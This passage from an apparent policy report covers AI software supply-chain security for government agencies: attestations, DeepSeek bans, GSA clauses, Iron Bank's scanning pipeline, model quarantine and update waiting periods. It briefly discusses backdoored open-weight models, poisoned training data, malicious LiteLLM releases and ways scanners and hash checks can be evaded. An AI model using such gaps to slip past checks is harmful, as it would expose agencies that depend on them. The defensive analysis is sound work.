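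LiteLLM's two compromises support both sides. The common form had producers state, among other things, that they separated and protected their build environments. Before the March attack, trying to complete the form honestly might have revealed that LiteLLM's scanner could reach its publishing credentials. By October the company had fixed this and could probably have signed the form honestly, but an attacker still published a malicious version. The form also did not cover open-source software that agencies downloaded for free, so many LiteLLM users would never have received a signed form.

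An attestation is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe, but it can make a supplier examine its own practices and gives the buyer a written promise to enforce. Agencies could get most of the benefit of both approaches if they all requested the same facts in the same format and each decided what was good enough. The January memorandum allows this, and Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) points out that the old form and related material remain available as optional tools. GSA's clause has since brought back attestations for AI suppliers' subcontractors.

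### Bans based on a supplier's country

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* required the Defense Department to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems within 30 days, by mid-January 2026. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from any company that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20% of. Contractors may not use any of this AI in their work for the department. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and critical missions.

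For other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the act required the secretary only to consider banning AI that poses a risk to national security. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the section as a ban on AI from all four countries, which is broader than the text. A contractor that relied on that summary might remove Alibaba's Qwen models unnecessarily, although it would be wise to check for later guidance from the department.

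GSA's first proposal, a March 2026 draft, was much broader. It prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. This would have excluded France's Mistral as well as DeepSeek, and required contractors to trace the origin of every open-source model component. Industry heavily criticized the draft, and GSA published a revision in June, as Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

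PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the revision's move towards judging foreign ownership by risk, but still objected that contractors could not realistically impose duties on the developers of open-weight models. A contractor can download such a model without any contract with its developer, so it can't make the developer agree to terms. ACT (2026), another trade group, wanted GSA to exempt open-source and open-weight developers that don't host services. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were also concerned that open-source AI might be excluded, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

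The final clause does not require contractors to pass on the rules about origin and foreign control for open-source components or "fully open" models. A fully open model is one whose weights, training data and code are all public. Wiley Rein explains that the clause separately defines open-weight models, for which only the weights are public. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is open-weight but not fully open.

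The best argument for a country ban is that inspection and testing cannot always rule out a backdoor, so it makes sense to consider who controls the supplier and whether a hostile government could give it orders. The case is strongest for hosted services, because the operator receives everything staff enter and can change the model at any time. The precedent, as Freshfields notes, is the 2019 defence act's ban on telecommunications equipment associated with Huawei.

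The argument for a ban is weaker for open weights that an agency runs on its own isolated machines, because the developer receives no data and can't change the model remotely. The remaining risk is a planted backdoor, and the TrojAI researchers found no coordinated attack of this kind in the public repositories they examined. France's Albert API has offered a DeepSeek model on trial to French government departments. A ban can also keep agencies from using models as capable as China's GLM-5.2.

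A supplier's country is also a poor guide to most of the risks in an AI software stack. The companies behind LiteLLM and Ray are both American, and an attacker anywhere can publish poisoned documents that end up in an American developer's training data. OMB's purchasing memorandum makes it government policy to maximise the use of American AI, but agencies that follow it still need every other check.

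Bans are also hard to enforce with a scanner. An agency can search its inventory for the name DeepSeek and compare file hashes with those of published DeepSeek models, but a model that a contractor has fine-tuned and renamed will pass both checks. Section 1532 does not specify whether a DeepSeek model fine-tuned by an American company counts as DeepSeek's, so a cautious contractor would assume it does. The 20% ownership rule is even harder to enforce, because an SBOM for AI lists a model's producer but not the producer's shareholders.

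The agency therefore has to rely on the supplier for this information too. A contract can require the supplier to name the original model behind each service, list everyone who has modified it, and give notice before replacing it. A false answer may be hard to detect, but it would give the agency grounds to end the contract.

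## A government scanning pipeline: the US Defense Department's Iron Bank

An agency that runs AI software on its own machines can inspect it before anyone uses it, instead of relying on what the supplier says about it. The US Defense Department does much of this work centrally through Iron Bank, a repository of hardened container images. Hardening an image means removing parts it doesn't need, installing fixes and tightening its settings. Iron Bank is open to the public, and many of its build files and scan results are online.

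Each organisation is responsible for evaluating an Iron Bank image and deciding whether to accept the risk. The image does not come with an authorisation to operate.

### From submission to publication

A software company or open-source contributor first fills in a form, and the Iron Bank team creates a repository for the project. According to Iron Bank's *Getting Started*, the contributor then supplies build instructions and a manifest, which lists the files to download for the build and their hashes. The image must use a base image that Iron Bank has already hardened. Contributors must justify any image that runs with full administrator rights.

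Iron Bank normally builds the image itself from these instructions. Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline* describes the main steps:

1. Semgrep, a static analysis tool, checks the build instructions for bad practice. Its warnings don't stop the build.
2. The pipeline downloads the files in the manifest and checks their hashes.
3. It builds the image without open internet access and produces an SBOM. The build can use only the downloaded files, other Iron Bank images, and packages that come through a proxy from PyPI and the indexes for Go, JavaScript and Ruby.
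4. Several tools scan the image. Anchore and Twistlock look for known flaws, ClamAV looks for known malware, and OpenSCAP checks settings against the department's rules. GitLab's dependency scanner adds findings but can't stop the pipeline.
5. The findings go to a tracker, where the contributor explains any that remain.
6. The pipeline signs the image and its SBOM and publishes them in Registry1, Iron Bank's image store.

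Members of the Container Hardening Team review a new image and the contributor's explanations before the last step. After publication, Iron Bank keeps checking the image for new CVEs, and the contributor has to deal with them. Iron Bank also rebuilds images every night, according to Camdon Theory's *Value of Trusted Sources*, part of a practitioner's unofficial guide.

Building without open internet access would have made it hard for the malicious Trivy and LiteLLM releases to send out stolen keys. It would not have kept LiteLLM 1.107.0 out of an image, because the build could still have fetched it through the PyPI proxy. The malware would then have run once the image went into service. Iron Bank's description of the pipeline mentions no waiting period for new packages.

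Approved vendors can instead supply a finished image, which Iron Bank only scans. This is quicker, but the vendor's build pipeline then needs as much protection as Iron Bank's.

### Which flaws Iron Bank accepts

An image can meet Iron Bank's standard with known flaws in it. Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets these limits:

| Severity | Time to explain | Time to repair or reduce the risk | Findings tolerated |
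|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days | 1 |
| High | 10 days | 35 days | 4 |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days | No number given |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days | No number given |

Iron Bank's *Justifications* lists the explanations a contributor can give. Several resemble the answers in a VEX statement. For example, an image may contain a flawed library for SSH remote logins but never run an SSH server, so the contributor can mark the flaw "not vulnerable". "False positive" applies only when the scanner identified the wrong thing. One scanner matched a JavaScript library called cookie with a flaw in an unrelated Rust library of the same name. An engineer on the hardening team reviews each explanation, which is a check on contributors who want their own product to look good.

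Iron Bank used to require explanations before it published an update. Under the policy in its *ABC/ORAs*, it now publishes updates as soon as the pipeline succeeds and collects the explanations afterwards, so security fixes reach users sooner. An image that later fails the criteria is labeled "Non-Compliant" but stays in Registry1. A deployment script that fetches the image won't check the label unless someone has programmed it to.

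The deadlines depend only on severity, although Iron Bank's tickets also show EPSS estimates and KEV listings. Fifteen days is far too long for an actively exploited critical flaw on a public server. CISA gives civilian agencies three days for such a flaw. A team that uses an Iron Bank image on a public server needs its own, shorter deadline for these flaws.

Iron Bank also gives each image an overall risk score. Its *Overall Risk Assessment* gives open vulnerabilities a weight of 90, and a successful pipeline run and the use of an automatic update tool 5 each. An image with newly poisoned software could score well because nobody has published a flaw for the scanners to find. An image with a program that the scanners fail to identify could also score well.

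### Three AI images and their findings

Iron Bank publishes an image of Triton, NVIDIA's open-source model server. A ticket for version 24.12.01, Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/triton-inference-server/server*, lists 170 new findings that still needed an explanation. Similar tickets cover Ollama, a program for running language models (Iron Bank's *chore(findings): shadowsedge/shadowllama/ollama*), and PyTorch (Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch (arm64)*). The tickets are undated, so the images may have changed since.

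| Image | Findings | Different flaws | Most serious | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton 24.12.01 | 170 | 38, plus 2 missing system updates | Medium | None |
| Ollama 0.11.11 | 157 | 68, plus 3 failed settings checks | Critical | None |
| PyTorch 2.6.0 | 33 | 12 | Medium | None |

The Triton list is long mainly because it repeats the same flaws. Binutils, a set of tools for building and inspecting compiled programs, accounts for 121 of the 170 findings but only 15 of the 38 flaws. Debian and Ubuntu split binutils into several packages, and Anchore reports each flaw once per package. A server that only answers requests may not need these tools. If it works without them, deleting them would remove 71% of the findings.

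The scanners' different identifiers add to the repetition. In another Triton image, described in Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/triton-inference-server/tritonserver*, two flaws in the text-template library jinja2 appear as four entries because Anchore lists them under GitHub identifiers and Twistlock under CVEs.

The highest EPSS estimate for Triton, 11%, is for a 2018 flaw in patch, a program that applies changes to files. Both scanners rate the flaw low, and it is probably harmless on a server where nobody uses patch. Removing the program would eliminate any risk from the flaw.

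Ollama's critical flaw is in Go's standard library, which is compiled into programs written in Go. Its EPSS estimate is only 0.013%. The ticket lists six high-severity findings, but they come from four CVEs and one failed settings check, so whether the image exceeds the limit of four depends on what counts as a finding. The base image has also reached the end of its supported life, according to the ticket. This seems more urgent than most of the individual flaws because fixes for them may no longer arrive.

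None of the 360 findings lists Triton, Ollama or PyTorch as the flawed package, but their own code may still have flaws. GitLab's *PyTorch* lists a flaw in version 2.6.0, the version covered by the PyTorch ticket, that can crash the program. The contributor may already have explained that flaw, which would keep it off a list of new findings, or the scanners may have missed it.

Triton's main program is particularly hard to scan. In Iron Bank's *Cannot use S3 bucket as model repository*, a user reports that the program comes as a prebuilt archive and that its build instructions are not in Iron Bank's repository. The hash in the manifest shows that the archive hasn't changed, but it doesn't show which libraries are inside or who compiled them. Camdon Theory, which otherwise praises Iron Bank's control over sources, calls such files "consistent binary blobs".

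Hardening can also break an image. Another user found that Iron Bank's Triton image failed to start on a machine with a graphics processor, while NVIDIA's own image worked. *Triton pod doesn't connect to GPU properly* records that one library file was 162 kilobytes instead of about 29 megabytes. A vulnerability scan would not report this, since a missing library has no known flaws. Iron Bank's pipeline can start an image and compare its output with the expected result, but that test is optional. An agency should require the test for model servers and run it on the type of graphics processor used in production.

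### Adding models to the process

The user who reported the archive was trying to load a model from cloud storage when the server started. When a model is loaded this way, Iron Bank can build, scan and sign the whole image without examining the model. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* treats protecting model code as a separate task and assigns responsibility for a Triton system's security to whoever deploys it.

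The table's middle column shows Iron Bank's documented practice for containers, and the right-hand column shows what an agency would have to add for models.

| Step | Iron Bank practice for containers | Addition for models |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Download listed files before the offline build | Download one exact revision to storage that production servers can't reach |
| Hash | Check each file against the manifest | Record a hash for every file, including templates and Python code |
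| Scan | Look for known flaws, malware and poor settings | Look for instructions in model files and check any code or templates |
| Convert | None | Change pickle files to safetensors and record the new hashes |
| Load in isolation | Optional test of whether the image works | Load the model with no network and no keys |
| Test behaviour | None | Run the agency's own test questions |
| Approve | Publish the signed image, SBOM and findings | Enter the exact model and its permitted uses in a registry |
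| Rescan | Check for new CVEs | Check again when scanners, advisories or the server change |

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use an older translation model that its developer published only as a pickle file. An engineer downloads the file to quarantine, a storage area with no connection to the live service, and records its hash before scanning it, so that the agency can later prove it scanned the same file it downloaded.

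The scan comes before conversion because converting a pickle file usually means loading it. Model scanners miss many attacks, so a clean result does not make loading safe. The engineer therefore converts the file on a temporary machine with no network connection, no access keys and no other data. Afterwards the agency keeps only the safetensors file, computes a new hash for it and deletes the machine.

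A safer format doesn't remove the need for isolated loading. GitLab's list includes a flaw that let a file run code even in PyTorch's weights-only mode. Debian lists a 2026 flaw that let a file in another PyTorch format, PT2, run code while PyTorch was reading it. During the isolated test, the engineer should record any attempt to connect to the internet, start another program or open files outside the model's folder, since a translation model doesn't need to do any of these while loading.

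A container may be too weak for this test because containers on the same computer share its operating system kernel, and a container with access to a graphics processor also uses the computer's graphics driver. A separate virtual machine gives better protection. Small models can run without a graphics processor, which avoids sharing the driver, but a large language model may need a dedicated test machine.

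The agency then tests the converted model with the serving software and settings it will use in production. For the translation model, staff could compare its translations of 200 old letters with the original model's translations and with human-checked ones. This could reveal a faulty conversion or poor quality in one language, but it is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

If the model passes, the agency adds it to an approved registry, which lists and stores the models its servers may load. The entry should include the source and revision, both sets of hashes, the scanner versions, the test results, the approved uses and the name of the person responsible. Servers should have read-only access to the registry. This matters for Triton because a model's folder can contain Python code that the server runs, so anyone who can write to the folder can run programs on the server.

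The registry prevents little if staff can bypass it. NSA's *Application and Workload Pillar* gives the example of an organisation that finds unapproved software on its computers, then connects its inventory to a central approval database so that only approved software can be installed. For models, the server can hash each file at startup and load only those whose hashes are in the registry.

How the agency rescans depends on what has changed. It can match its SBOMs against new advisories every day without loading anything. This is worth automating for serving software, since Akaoma's *vllm CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counts 27 CVEs for vLLM between late January 2025 and early March 2026, or about one every 15 days. Models rarely have CVEs, so the agency should scan them again when the scanner gets new rules, and search its registry when researchers name a malicious account or file. It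 should also repeat the behaviour test for each new version of the serving software, because an update can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

### How long to wait before installing a new release

An internal registry can also hold packages and container images, and block any release that is less than a set number of days old. Attacks on AI software since 2022 show what different waiting periods would have achieved. The last row assumes that LiteLLM published the fix and the advisory at the same time.

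| Case | Timing | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious torchtriton, December 2022 | Available for about five days | Too short for most victims | Avoids the attack |
| Malicious LiteLLM, March 2026 | In quarantine within three hours | Avoids the attack | Avoids the attack |
| Malicious LiteLLM, October 2026 | In quarantine within two hours | Avoids the attack | Avoids the attack |
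| LiteLLM database flaw, April 2026 | Attacks reported within 36 hours | Leaves 12 hours to install the fix | Leaves the gateway exposed for up to 5.5 days |

A one-day wait works for all three LiteLLM cases, but only if the team can test and install an update in half a day and someone detects a malicious release quickly. A one-week wait protects better against malicious releases that are discovered slowly, but it dangerously delays urgent fixes.

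The delay for the database flaw may have been shorter than the table suggests, because LiteLLM released the corrected version before it published the advisory. If the gap was two days, an agency with a seven-day wait would have been exposed for 3.5 days instead of 5.5. If it was 5.5 days or more, the agency could have had the fix by the time the attacks began.

For container images, the registry has to measure age from the day a digest first appeared. The "latest" and "main-stable" labels that pointed to malicious LiteLLM images in October had existed long before the attack, so a rule based on the label's age would have allowed the images.

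Most agencies will need an exception for security fixes. A sensible rule would let a team skip the wait if an advisory covers the version it runs and an attacker could reach the flaw. If the team can block the vulnerable function or take the server off the internet, it can often wait without much risk.

An attacker who knows about the exception could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. The October attacker had a token that controlled every LiteLLM repository, and could perhaps have published a false advisory from the project's own account. The team should therefore seek confirmation from outside the project, such as a report by the researcher who found the flaw. Waiting for a KEV listing would be safer but often too slow, as it was for the Starlette flaw.

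Outside confirmation isn't enough either, because an attacker could wait for a real flaw and publish a malicious "fix" for it. The team should compare the new release with the old one and run the new one in isolation. A fix to a permission check, for example, shouldn't add a compiled program or a file that runs whenever Python starts. A second person should approve the exception, which should cover only that release.

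### What happens if everybody waits

Waiting to install a release protects an agency partly because other people install it first. In March, a developer discovered the malicious LiteLLM version when it used up a computer's memory. If every user had waited a week, that computer might have crashed a week later, along with thousands of others.

Public bodies alone are unlikely to cause this problem. In March, people downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times, so a few hundred fewer government installations would hardly have delayed the discovery. A waiting period built into the standard Python installer would be more likely to cause it, because discovery would then depend much more on security companies and others who examine packages without using them in production. They can find problems quickly, as in October, when a security researcher reported the malicious release after 27 minutes.

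Attackers could also adapt by writing malware that does nothing for its first ten days. This would defeat a simple wait, though not necessarily a scanner that reads the code. A government that asks all its agencies to wait should therefore have one team examine new releases of important packages on the day they appear and share the results. The wait gives that team time to work, and the agencies no longer depend entirely on outsiders to find the problem.

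A team that waits a long time before updating an image can end up neglecting the update. Chainguard, which sells hardened images, points out that a team using the same digest for six months is running six-month-old software, however quickly the publisher released fixes. Iron Bank's nightly rebuilds don't help a team that never moves to a newer digest. A team that delays updates needs an automatic reminder when the waiting period ends, and someone who has time to act on it.

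### Isolated networks

On a network with no internet connection, staff have to bring in container images and model weights, which may go to different places. DataRobot's *NVIDIA NIM air-gap deployment guide*, for example, puts images in an internal registry and weights in a separate store. If staff update one without the other, a new server could end up running an old model that nobody has tested with it. The approved registry should record which versions work together, and staff should check the hashes of both the image and the weights after the transfer.

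A monthly transfer also acts as a waiting period. Most malicious releases will have been removed from public indexes by then, but the agency may still have a copy it downloaded earlier. Staff should check the package against current advisories just before transferring it. They also need to have practised a faster procedure for urgent fixes.

The agency can reduce the delay in rescanning by keeping a copy of its SBOMs on a connected network, where a scanner can check them against the latest advisories. Staff then carry only the important results to the isolated network. This works well for public images such as Iron Bank's, but a classified system's full component list may be too sensitive to keep on the connected network.

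### Staffing and smaller public bodies

If an engineer spent ten minutes on each of the 170 findings in the Triton ticket, the review would take more than 28 hours. Grouping the findings into 38 flaws would reduce this to about six hours, and removing binutils would reduce it to less than four. The ten minutes is an assumption, and a difficult flaw could take days. But merging duplicates and deleting unused software save more time than speeding up the review of each finding.

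There is little public evidence on the cost of these processes, but *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports criticism of the federal authorisation process as ineffective, slow and duplicative. Iron Bank can reduce the duplication by sharing one set of scans and explanations, but each organisation still has to judge the image in its own system.

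A town council could download a hardened image from Iron Bank, but it may have no one who can judge whether a flaw in Go's standard library matters. It would probably do better to use a shared national or regional service that publishes approved images and models together. If the council must run its own AI server, it could limit itself to one supported image and a few safetensors models, keep the server off the public internet, and pay a supplier to install urgent fixes. The contract should specify who receives alerts outside working hours and who has permission to switch the server off.
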